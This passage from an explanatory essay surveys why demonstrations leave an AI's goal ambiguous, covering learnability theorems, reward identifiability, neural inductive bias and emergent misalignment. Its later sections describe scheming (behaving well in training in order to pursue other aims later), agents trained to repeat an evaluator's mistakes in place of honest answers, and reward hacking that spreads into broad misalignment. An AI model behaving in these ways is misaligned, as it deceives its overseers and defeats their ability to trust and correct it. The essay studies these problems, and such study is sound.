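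Suppose some learner can identify all of these goals. The person shows it c repeatedly. That is a complete sequence for G₀, so the learner must eventually guess G₀. Once it does, the person switches to bc. If they kept showing bc forever, the whole sequence would be complete for G₁, so the learner must eventually guess G₁. Then the person switches to bbc, and so on. The resulting sequence contains every trace that G∞ allows, but the learner's guess never stops changing, so it fails to identify G∞.

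The theorem is about the class of goals as a whole. A learner that always guesses G∞ is right only when the goal is G∞. A learner that always guesses the tightest goal identifies every goal except G∞.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes of goals a learner can identify from good examples. Each goal in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its traces that no strictly tighter goal in the class allows in full, and a program must be able to list these sets. The single trace bbc is a tell-tale for G₂, because G₀ and G₁ exclude it. G∞ has no tell-tale. If the longest trace in a finite set of its traces has m flips, the tighter goal Gₘ allows the whole set.

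A finite list of goals always meets Angluin's condition. For each tighter goal on the list, the learner picks one trace that the original goal allows and the tighter one forbids, and these traces form the original goal's tell-tale. For the intended goal in the corridor, F c with "a before c", the traces ac and bac are enough. The only constraints in the corridor language that hold on both are F a, F c and "a before c", so a learner that always picks the tightest formula settles on the intended goal after seeing these two traces.

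Gold's sequence includes every trace that satisfies the goal, but a person in the original corridor can show only what the building permits. The corridor never produces ac or bac, and for all fifteen goals that require the exit it permits only abc. Within that building the fifteen goals define the same language, so demonstrations there cannot distinguish them. Chou and colleagues' indistinguishable formulas are a version of this problem for a demonstrator who minimises cost.

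Gold's theorem therefore does not apply to the finite list, but the ambiguity remains. Gold also showed that a learner given labelled examples, both good and bad, can eventually settle on a correct formula. It goes through a list of all formulas and always guesses the first that fits the labels. In the corridor, however, labels do not help choose among the fifteen formulas, because every possible failure (stopping at the entrance, the key or the lamp) is a failure under all of them.

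### A reward that fits one environment

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar result, even with evidence that is in one way much richer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the learner knows the expert's exact policy, including the probability of every action in every state. They also assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, known as entropy regularisation. Such an expert takes every action some of the time, and better ones more often.

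This assumption matters because an ordinary optimal expert shows only which action is best. A constant reward, under which every action is equally good, would explain anything that expert did. The regularised expert's probabilities also show how much better one action is than another.

Even so, the reward remains open. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) for the probability that this leads to state s′, γ for the discount and λ for the weight of the bonus. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with π are exactly those of the form

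f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ over s′ of T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free.

The function v is the expert's expected future return from each state. An expert may favour an action for its immediate reward or for the future return it leads to, and its behaviour reveals only the sum of the two. Suppose a reward function gives the robot an extra 0.999 for stepping onto the key's square, then a penalty of 1 for any action it takes there. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the two cancel, so the robot behaves as if neither existed. If a builder reroutes the passage so that the same step leads elsewhere, the robot still gets the extra reward but not the penalty, so it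 now has a reason to take that step whenever it can.

The formula contains T, so the set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour depends on the environment in which the expert acted. A reward can therefore fit that behaviour perfectly and still lead to bad actions in a different environment.

### What a second environment adds

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment can remove the freedom. Both policies must come from a single f, so equating the two versions of the formula gives one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the two experts' value functions, 2n numbers in all. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation

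w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. (The tilde marks the second environment.) For such a pair, they prove that at most one reward fits both experts, apart from an added constant, which never changes what an agent does.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition a computer can check. They put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. They warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors, so a check that uses estimated transition probabilities can give the wrong answer.

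The fifteen corridor goals also needed at least two layouts, but for a different reason. An observer of the corridor robot sees one best run per layout, while the learner in Cao and colleagues' framework knows every action probability. A temporal goal fits that framework only if the state records progress, such as whether the robot already has the key.

If the state includes something that actions cannot affect, demonstrations cannot fully identify the reward, however many experts provide them. Rolland and colleagues prove this for "exogenous" variables such as weather or stock prices. A bonus for sunny days changes the reward but not the best action in any such environment. The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can change the weather. But if the variable is the amount of daylight in the corridor and the next building has blinds the robot can close, demonstrations in buildings without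 blinds cannot show whether the reward depends on daylight.

These results also depend on knowing the expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this matters with a two-state example. We can picture the states as a dark room and a lit room, with the expert earning a reward of 1 for every step in the lit room. In the first environment, the expert's actions do not affect which room comes next. In the second, one action taken in the dark room raises the probability that the next room is dark by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

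A reversed reward, which gives −1 in the lit room, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly when β is small, because neither expert had a choice that mattered much. A learner with a finite number of demonstrations could easily infer it. In a third environment, the dark room always leads to the lit one, and in the lit room the agent can choose to stay or go. An agent that always takes the best action for the reversed reward leaves the lit room every time it arrives, and collects about half the true reward available.

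Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. In each environment, some changes to the reward go undetected, and these changes form a subspace. The rank condition requires the two environments' subspaces to share only constants, while the angle measures how close they come to sharing more. If the angle is wide enough, a reward that nearly fits both experts works in any environment with the same states and actions. With only one expert, they can guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original. Cao and colleagues had already noted that errors in the estimated policies matter more when the equations are nearly redundant.

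### Choosing which dynamics to observe

If demonstrations in some environments reveal more about the reward than in others, the learner should choose the environments. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to remove the ambiguity that matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers an experimenter who has a fixed set of environments and for whom demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

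Their method first observes the expert in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most additional information. They measure information by how much a small change in the reward would alter the expert's best policy there. No number of demonstrations can reveal a change that would leave that policy the same.

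For environments in the available set, they prove that the worst-case loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term for aspects of the reward that matter there but that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. In the corridor example, if every available building has the key on the only path to the exit, someone could watch experts for years without learning whether the key matters.

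In tests on small random environments with 20 states, the two-phase method outperformed taking turns when the available environments differed unevenly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments was 0.14 for the two-phase method, 0.20 for taking turns and 0.24 for a single fixed environment. Skipping the first phase reduced the loss slightly further, to 0.13, although the guarantee depends on that phase. When all the available environments gave the same information, choosing among them did not help.

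From 100 random mazes, the method often chose ones where the expert could not reach any goal. An expert of the assumed kind then wanders evenly, which shows that no square it can reach is better than another. The corridor robot, with its fixed formula, revealed much less when its goal was impossible, because it stayed at the entrance.

The proofs cover finite environments, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an expert whose degree of randomness the learner knows. If the learner is wrong about that randomness, it incurs a further loss proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

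A person can also supply evidence that no demonstration in the available buildings would contain, such as a comparison of two runs. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback, including such comparisons, as the set of rewards that fit it, and keep only the rewards that belong to every set. If the person says that "key, then exit" (ac) is at least as good as "exit, then key" (ca) in the open room, that rules out four of the fifteen goals, including F c. Under those four, ca would be better because it is two steps shorter.

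### Agents that training cannot tell apart

With a trained agent, the developer is the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) models the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows stand for causal influence. The nodes are the agent's decisions, its utility (the training objective), and chance variables such as the layout of the building. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it makes the decision. A new environment is a change in the probabilities of some variables.

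In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy to every such distribution σ. It is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions S with respect to a utility U if its policy is optimal for U under every σ in S. The ambiguity described earlier, which the paper calls "goal-environment ambiguity", exists when U and another utility Ũ have the same optimal policies under every σ in S. Ũ "substantially diverges" from U if, under some σ, every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal for U. The agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent was robustly capable for U on the training distributions, but on new distributions it is robustly capable for some other Ũ and its policies are very suboptimal for U.

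No agent in the CoinRun experiments strictly meets this definition, because none played optimally. Like Langosco and colleagues' definition, it would count the robot that never learned to climb the ladder to the lamp as a case of goal misgeneralization.

The paper's general result, its Lemma 1, concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralises. With the corridor as the only training environment, the intended goal as U and F c as Ũ, the argument goes as follows:

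1. Take an agent that is optimal for F c in every building. Such an agent exists, because an agent can be any rule that assigns policies to environments.
2. In the corridor, the best policy for F c is also the best for the intended goal, since both give abc.
3. The agent is therefore robustly capable in training, so the strategy may output it.
4. In the open room, the agent walks straight out and earns 0, where 0.994 was possible.

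The argument holds under a weaker condition than the definition requires. Step 2 uses only the fact that policies optimal for the proxy are also optimal for the intended goal, which is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a non-distinguishing level.

Divergence is the more restrictive condition. A robot that pursues "key, then lamp, then exit" still achieves the intended goal, but takes a detour. For that goal to diverge substantially, the lamp would have to be about 1,500 steps from both the key and the exit, so that the detour cuts the return from 0.994 to about 0.05. Removing the lamp would not produce divergence, because the robot's goal would be impossible and every policy, including the right one, would be equally good for it.

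### From corridors to honesty

The paper's main theorem applies the lemma to an agent that answers questions, such as one that judges whether code is correct and earns reward when its answer matches a human engineer's judgment. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, the objective of giving the answer most likely to be true and the objective of giving the engineer's answer have the same optimal policies in training. The two objectives require different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. By the lemma, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that predicts the engineer instead of an honest one.

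A companion theorem covers an engineer who makes predictable mistakes during training. In that case every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns reward. This conclusion is stronger than the main theorem's, but it applies when the feedback is wrong, whereas the main theorem covers feedback that is correct but does not determine the goal.

Together, the two theorems undermine the remedy of adding a separating environment, which worked in the corridor. Here, that means adding code with subtle bugs to the training set. But the engineer misjudges that code, and if the agent can predict the misjudgments, it learns to repeat them from the added examples. A separating environment helps only if someone can score behaviour in it correctly, which was easy in the corridor because the robot either had the key or didn't.

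The abstract states a stronger result than the theorem proves. It says that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem also requires indifference, which the paper defines as the algorithm being able to output either agent "for all the developers know". The theorem therefore does not cover a strategy known to favour honest agents, even if its feedback depends only on behaviour. It also does not cover a strategy that uses evidence about the agent's internal workings to exclude the engineer-predicting agent.

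The assumption of robust capability is a smaller weakness than it appears, because perfect capability is the case most favourable to the developer, and the ambiguity remains even then. Real training settles for roughly optimal agents, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem relies on that looser standard.

### The step that all three proofs share

| | Formulas | Rewards | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
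| Evidence | Every trace that satisfies the goal, in an endless sequence | An expert's exact action probabilities in one environment | Optimal behaviour in every training distribution |
| What stays open | At every stage, whether the goal is G∞ or a tighter one | One number for each state | Every objective with the same optimal policies in training |
| What can settle it | Labelled failures, or a class in which every goal has a tell-tale | A second environment that differs enough | New distributions with correct feedback, or evidence beyond behaviour |

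If two goals produce the same observations, any method that uses only those observations gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one. Gold's proof uses this step repeatedly. A learner that has seen c and bc could be watching someone with goal G₁ or G∞. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the rewards that cannot be told apart by observing one policy, and Lemma 1 relies on an agent that scores as well as the right one throughout training. Faster computers would not resolve these ambiguities, although they would help with the search problems that Mascle and colleagues proved hard.

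Adding environments resolves the ambiguity for the fifteen corridor goals and for many rewards, but not for exogenous variables or for questions that the evaluator gets wrong.

The step these arguments share also gives no probabilities. In Gold's proof, the teacher withholds each new trace until the learner has committed to a guess, which is a worst case and not how anyone teaches. Cao and colleagues describe a set of rewards without saying which members are common, and Lemma 1 shows only that training "may" output the wrong agent. The theorem about an evaluator with predictable mistakes is the exception, because it applies to every robustly capable agent.

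Counting the candidates does not give the missing probabilities, because the result depends on what is counted. "Key, then lamp, then exit" is one of the fifteen goals that require the exit, so weighting the goals equally gives it a probability of about 7%. But the fifteen goals came from 32 conjunctions, eight of which express this goal, so weighting the conjunctions equally gives 25%. The equal weights on rewards that Lazzati and Metelli examined have the same problem. To know how often training produces each goal, a developer needs information about the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, and none of these proofs describes that bias.

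## Where formulas are a poor guide to neural networks

The corridor example also differs most from real training in its inductive bias. The robot picks its goal from a short list a person wrote, using a rule a person chose, and then carries out that goal without mistakes. A neural network has no such list or stated rule, and it makes mistakes.

### Why six out of fifteen is not a probability

In the open room, six of the fifteen goals send the robot to the key before the exit. This 40% share depends on how someone wrote the goals down, as does the probability of the strict order, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that a robot trained in the corridor will do what the person wanted.

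| What we count | Candidates that require the exit | Of these, key before exit in the open room | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct goals | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Distinct goals, with F(a ∧ F c) added to the language | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Conjunctions as written, before merging | 32 | 20 | 63% |

Of the 32 conjunctions, 16 contain "a before c" and another four imply it because they contain the other two orderings. The added constraint F(a ∧ F c) requires the robot to reach the exit at some point after the key. It creates five new goals, and the robot goes to the key first under all five. The robot and the room are the same in all three rows.

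Nobody gives a neural network a list of events to record, so from camera images it might learn to respond to the exit, to a bright patch of floor in front of the exit, or to the end of the corridor. A researcher can always think of another possibility.

People have used the same kind of counting in arguments about AI risk. An AI system is scheming if it behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming includes the argument that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while a system that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. If so, the argument goes, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

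In 2024, AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answered with a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. A network that has learned 992 of these problems could give any answer to the rest, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit its training perfectly. Nearly all of them fail on new problems, yet real networks trained this way do learn to add. Networks that fit their training data but fail on new examples do exist. When researchers rewarded a network for doing badly on unseen examples, it reached near-perfect accuracy in training and did no better than chance on a test. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy, even though many such bad networks were close by.

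The essay blames the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when we know of nothing that favours one. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, illustrates the trouble with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point anywhere in the circle, so "random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

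A commenter on the post objects that training is one definite process, however little we know about it, and that almost any process not designed to favour friendly goals would rarely produce them. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. The two roughly agree that counting possibilities provides some evidence, though the author adds that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works.

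Despite this objection, the corridor's list still has a more limited use. We can use it to show that the demonstration fits at least fifteen goals and to identify the rooms that distinguish them, neither of which requires probabilities. Enlarging the language can add goals that fit the demonstration but can't remove any.

### What "simple" means for a network

Some commenters on the essay would count settings of the network's weights instead of goals, because more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work in which researchers gave networks random weights and found that the resulting functions leaned sharply towards simple ones. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. This leaning, called simplicity bias, exists before any training.

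The claim that training favors simple goals sounds like the rule that picks the shortest formula. If each extra symbol halved a formula's probability, F c (two symbols) would be 32 times as probable as the intended goal (seven). But a formula's length depends on the language. In the corridor language, "key, lamp and exit in any order" takes eight symbols and "key, then lamp, then exit" takes twelve. If the language had an operator for "then", the strict order could be written "a then b then c", which has five symbols and is shorter than the any-order formula. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion they mean and how training is supposed to select for it. AI Optimists add that if "simple" means short in a language that gives short names to likely things, it just means "likely".

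Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use a measure that makes no reference to any language. They take two training inputs x₁ and x₂, blend one gradually into the other, and add up how much the network's output changes along the way:

TV(f) = average over pairs (x₁, x₂) of ∫ |f′(x)| dx, taken from x₁ to x₂

A function is simple in this sense if its output changes little between typical inputs. When the robot stands at the exit, holding the key changes the picture by only a few pixels. The intended goal requires opposite actions with and without the key, while F c requires the same action in both cases, so F c is probably simpler on this measure too. But "always move right" is simpler still, and the corridor language cannot express it.

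Teney and colleagues then asked whether simplicity bias is always an advantage. Most networks pass the signal in each unit through a fixed function called a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and earlier work had traced much of the bias to this function. They used a program to search for the replacement that made the network generalise best on each dataset. For classifying images the replacement brought little benefit, and when the search started from a ReLU it ended at a smooth variant already in wide use. When the network instead had to output the class of the same images as a number, the new functions clearly improved accuracy, and the better networks were more complex. On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and changing the function closed the gap.

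The result most relevant to goals concerns shortcuts, where a misleading feature predicts the right answer throughout training. Different replacement functions steered the networks towards different features of the image, so the choice of function can help determine which of several equally good cues a network relies on. Complexity did not explain everything, since on one image dataset networks of equal complexity reached different accuracies depending on the function they used. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) likewise distinguishes the role of simplicity bias in different kinds of image task, and notes that earlier ways of measuring it relied on carefully controlled datasets.

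The preference can also change with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule and again to describe whatever the rule fails to predict, and it looks for the lowest total. Suppose the intended goal costs K more bits to describe than F c, and every run in a separating room costs a learner with F c another m bits. The intended goal wins once

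(number of separating runs) × m > K

With K = 200 and m = 5, F c stops winning after just over 40 separating runs. If all the runs come from the original corridor, F c wins however many there are. Marty and colleagues report that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same sequence as an ideal compressor, though their test was a partly artificial prediction task. The condition above depends on the number of separating runs, not their share. The mouse agents that went for the dish instead of the cheese do not fit this condition well, since much longer training helped them only slightly.

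Some of a network's bias comes from its starting weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave four types of network a task close to inferring formulas. Each of 16 objects had four two-valued features, such as red or blue and striped or solid, and the network had to infer a rule like "feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1" from a few labelled objects. With random starting weights, five examples and 200 training steps, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the type of network and the format of the data. The researchers then tuned the starting weights on many other rules. After that, accuracy was 82% to 86% after a single training step, and the types of network differed much less. In another of their tasks, all four types generalised badly to problems far from those used to tune the starting weights.

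### Red crosses and red diamonds

An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross might be learning to seek red things or crosses. A formula learner has no basis for choosing between these goals, because "eventually red" and "eventually cross" are equally short and neither is stricter. Brown and Young measured how networks resolve this ambiguity and how their earlier training affects the result.

Brown and Young's agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes, newly generated for every episode. Each training maze had a goal object in one of three colours and one of four shapes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents each trained on one kind of object for 3 million steps. Brown and Young then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents,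 or 108 in total.

For the test, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 kinds of object, including a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. Every agent played 100 runs with each of the 276 possible pairs.

Shape tended to matter more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, went for crosses of other colours more than for other red things. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.

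Agents kept pursuing features of earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds. If two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened it, and the new feature gained much less than it would have in an untrained agent. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the result considerably. When the stages shared no feature, their order made little difference. Agents trained on a wider range of features also pursued more of the objects in the test.

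Brown and Young built a small model that predicts these preferences from the list of training stages. It gives each of the ten features a number, and the value v of an object is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape. If that object is alone in a maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training on an object g raises v(g) towards a ceiling of 1/τ, where τ stands for how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the ceiling is about 1.43. The values of other objects change at the same time, by an amount that depends on their similarity to g:

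change in v(y) = (1/τ − v(g)) × K(y, g) / K(g, g)

K is a table of similarities between features, fitted to the agents' behaviour. Each feature's similarity to itself measures how strongly that feature drives generalisation. This value is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, so an agent learns more about red than about diamonds from a red diamond. The results below come from putting the published similarities into the formula, with every value starting at zero for simplicity.

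| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

An agent that already seeks red diamonds gives a red cross a value of 0.60 simply because it is red. In the second stage, that value has to rise by only 0.83, compared with 1.43 for a fresh agent, and part of the increase again goes to red. "Cross" therefore ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97.

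To fit the model, they trained another 190 agents, adding a second, unrewarded object to some of the mazes. With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model's average error (the distance between predicted and observed frequencies) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing equal chances for every outcome. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stages matter. The order of the stages has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation, since a version that included all the stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153. When fitted only on agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the outcomes of agents with two stages much better than guessing did (0.185 against 0.378).

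A list of ten features, written by the experimenters, predicts much of the behaviour of a network with 4.8 million weights, which is some of the best evidence in favour of the comparison. The formula learner lacks a table of how strongly each feature attracts a network, and that has to come from experiments. The twenty agents in the proposed corridor experiment could supply a first estimate of these strengths for the six constraints. The list probably works so well here because Brown and Young built their world out of those ten features. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, on one type of network. They caution that adding up features may fail for goals with a more complex structure. The corridor's goal has such a structure, because the exit is worth reaching only once the robot has the key.

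### Preferences that come in degrees

A robot with the goal "key before exit" fetches the key first in every room where it can. Brown and Young's agents followed no such rule. They reached one object more often than another, perhaps in 70 runs out of 100, and a formula about single runs can't describe that tendency.

The agents' behaviour was nevertheless orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object, as in chess ratings, so that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two objects' scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the rest. This method would have failed for an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects they had never seen together.

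The 89.73% excludes near-ties, pairs in which the two objects' shares of the successful runs differed by less than ten percentage points. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to chance. With 100 runs, a gap of ten points is about one standard error, so in the closest remaining pairs the preferred object might change if someone repeated the test. The figure also measures only the direction of each preference, so an agent that chose its favourite 60% of the time in every pair would count as perfectly coherent.

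Each constraint in a formula could have a weight instead of being either held or not held. A robot might then value having the key at 0.6 and reaching the exit at 1, with a small penalty per step, and separating rooms would measure the weights instead of eliminating goals. This still assumes one set of weights for the whole agent, but in CoinRun the network that chose actions and the network that predicted reward had learned different goals.

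AI Optimists object to the idea of an underlying goal. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. The flies are small black dots, so a frog that aims at small black dots eats just as well as one that aims at flies, and natural selection cannot favour either aim. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but AI Optimists conclude that the frog has no precise aim. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a description that people apply afterwards. Training, they argue, then only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations the system is likely to meet, which is easier than giving it the right goal.

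In the corridor example, though, "goal" need only be shorthand for what the robot does in each layout, including layouts nobody has built yet. Similarly, a frog that sees a black pellet will either snap at it or not, whatever we say about its aims. A guarantee of good behaviour in likely situations helps only if the designer knows which situations are likely.

### When lack of skill looks like a goal

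The planner in the corridor never makes mistakes, so a wrong run always means a wrong goal, but a network with the intended goal can still go wrong. Suppose a robot with the intended goal overlooks the key in one open room out of five and walks straight out, while a robot whose only goal is to leave always walks straight out. A single run c then multiplies the odds of the leaving goal over the intended one by five, but it doesn't rule out the intended goal. Three such runs in three unrelated rooms multiply the odds by 125. But if the robot overlooks the key only from one angle, a hundred runs in the same room repeat one mistake and give no more evidence than the first. The mouse agents failed for some positions of the cheese and not others, which suggests that network errors often depend on the situation in this way.

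Brown and Young's record of runs that reached neither object has the same ambiguity. Most objects scored lower than reaching nothing, which the model treats as a lack of interest. But an agent that headed for a green circle and got stuck behind a wall would leave the same record as one that ignored it. Using a new maze in every training episode reduces this ambiguity. An agent that reliably reaches red crosses in unfamiliar mazes can find its way around, so if it doesn't reach green circles, it is more likely not seeking them than unable to reach them.

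Perception is harder to separate from preference. No agent trained with circles, but in the fitted table, training on diamonds raises the value of circles by more than a third as much as it raises the value of diamonds. The images were only 16 pixels across, so the agents may have mistaken circles for diamonds. Alternatively, they may have told the shapes apart and pursued both. Both explanations would produce the same scores, but the first is a perceptual limit that sharper images might remove.

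Even a network with an explicit goal inside it may not behave like the corridor planner. AI Optimists imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, uses a second program to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that if the system generated more plans, it would eventually find some that wrongly get low estimates, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. A researcher who found the goal "avoid lawsuits" inside this system would predict its behaviour badly. The corridor planner checks each run against its formula exactly, so it has no estimation errors to exploit.

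The small model's assumption of perfect planning is unrealistic but arguably useful, because it rules out poor planning as a cause of failure and leaves only ambiguity about the goal. A neural network can also fail for lack of skill, so an experimenter has to test skill separately, as in the proposed corridor experiment.

### What a language model brings to its training

Brown and Young's agents began with random weights. Language models have already learned from enormous amounts of text before any later training, and a series of studies shows that this strongly affects what they learn next. One example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After further training on a narrow task with bad examples, a model behaves harmfully in areas unrelated to the task. One such task is reward hacking, which means collecting reward through a flaw in the scoring without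 doing the work.

The examples fit at least two descriptions. The model could learn to cheat on this type of task, or it could learn to behave like the sort of character who cheats. Both would produce the same answers in training. This doesn't quite fit the earlier definitions of goal misgeneralization, because the examples are themselves bad, unlike the corridor's reward. But both cases raise the question of which description the model will learn, and here it often learns the broader one.

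The likely reason is that the model already had the character. Before any harmful training, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a persona. It reports that narrow training then uses these directions, which it compared with matched random ones. It also cites earlier findings that separately trained models change in nearly the same direction, and that different narrow tasks alter overlapping parts of the weights.

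In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the character using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. In four openly available models, harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. The researchers could also adjust single features by hand. Turning them up in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting them in a misaligned model returned it to nearly normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

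In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to find the narrow reading, a model that did the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Such a model may still exist, but changing the schedule is not an easy way to get one. They also found that they could use a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the harmful training, to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards, so the outcome depended partly on the model's state before that training.

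How much the earlier training text matters may depend on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which the researchers controlled all the text the model was trained on beforehand. They varied the share of that text showing the "misaligned" way of doing tasks from about a third to all of it. For an easy task, the share hardly affected how far the bad behaviour spread after narrow training. For a hard one, the spread to other areas, relative to the change in the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased.

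The most direct test changes the earlier training text but keeps the reward hacking. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave a model additional documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being bad. This removed the broad misalignment. After standard safety training, by contrast, the model behaved well in chats but was still misaligned when it carried out tasks as an agent.

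A Bayesian formula learner depends on its prior in a similar way, as the false rule about the fork and the spoon showed. In this respect, the small model is a better description of language models than of agents that start from random weights.

The programmer of a formula learner can print out its prior, and every goal in that prior uses the same few events. Suppose the corridor robot had read thousands of stories about burglars before anyone showed it how to take the key and leave. "Do what a burglar would do" fits that demonstration as well as the intended goal does. That goal also applies in buildings with no key, lamp or exit sign, and no combination of the six constraints can express it.
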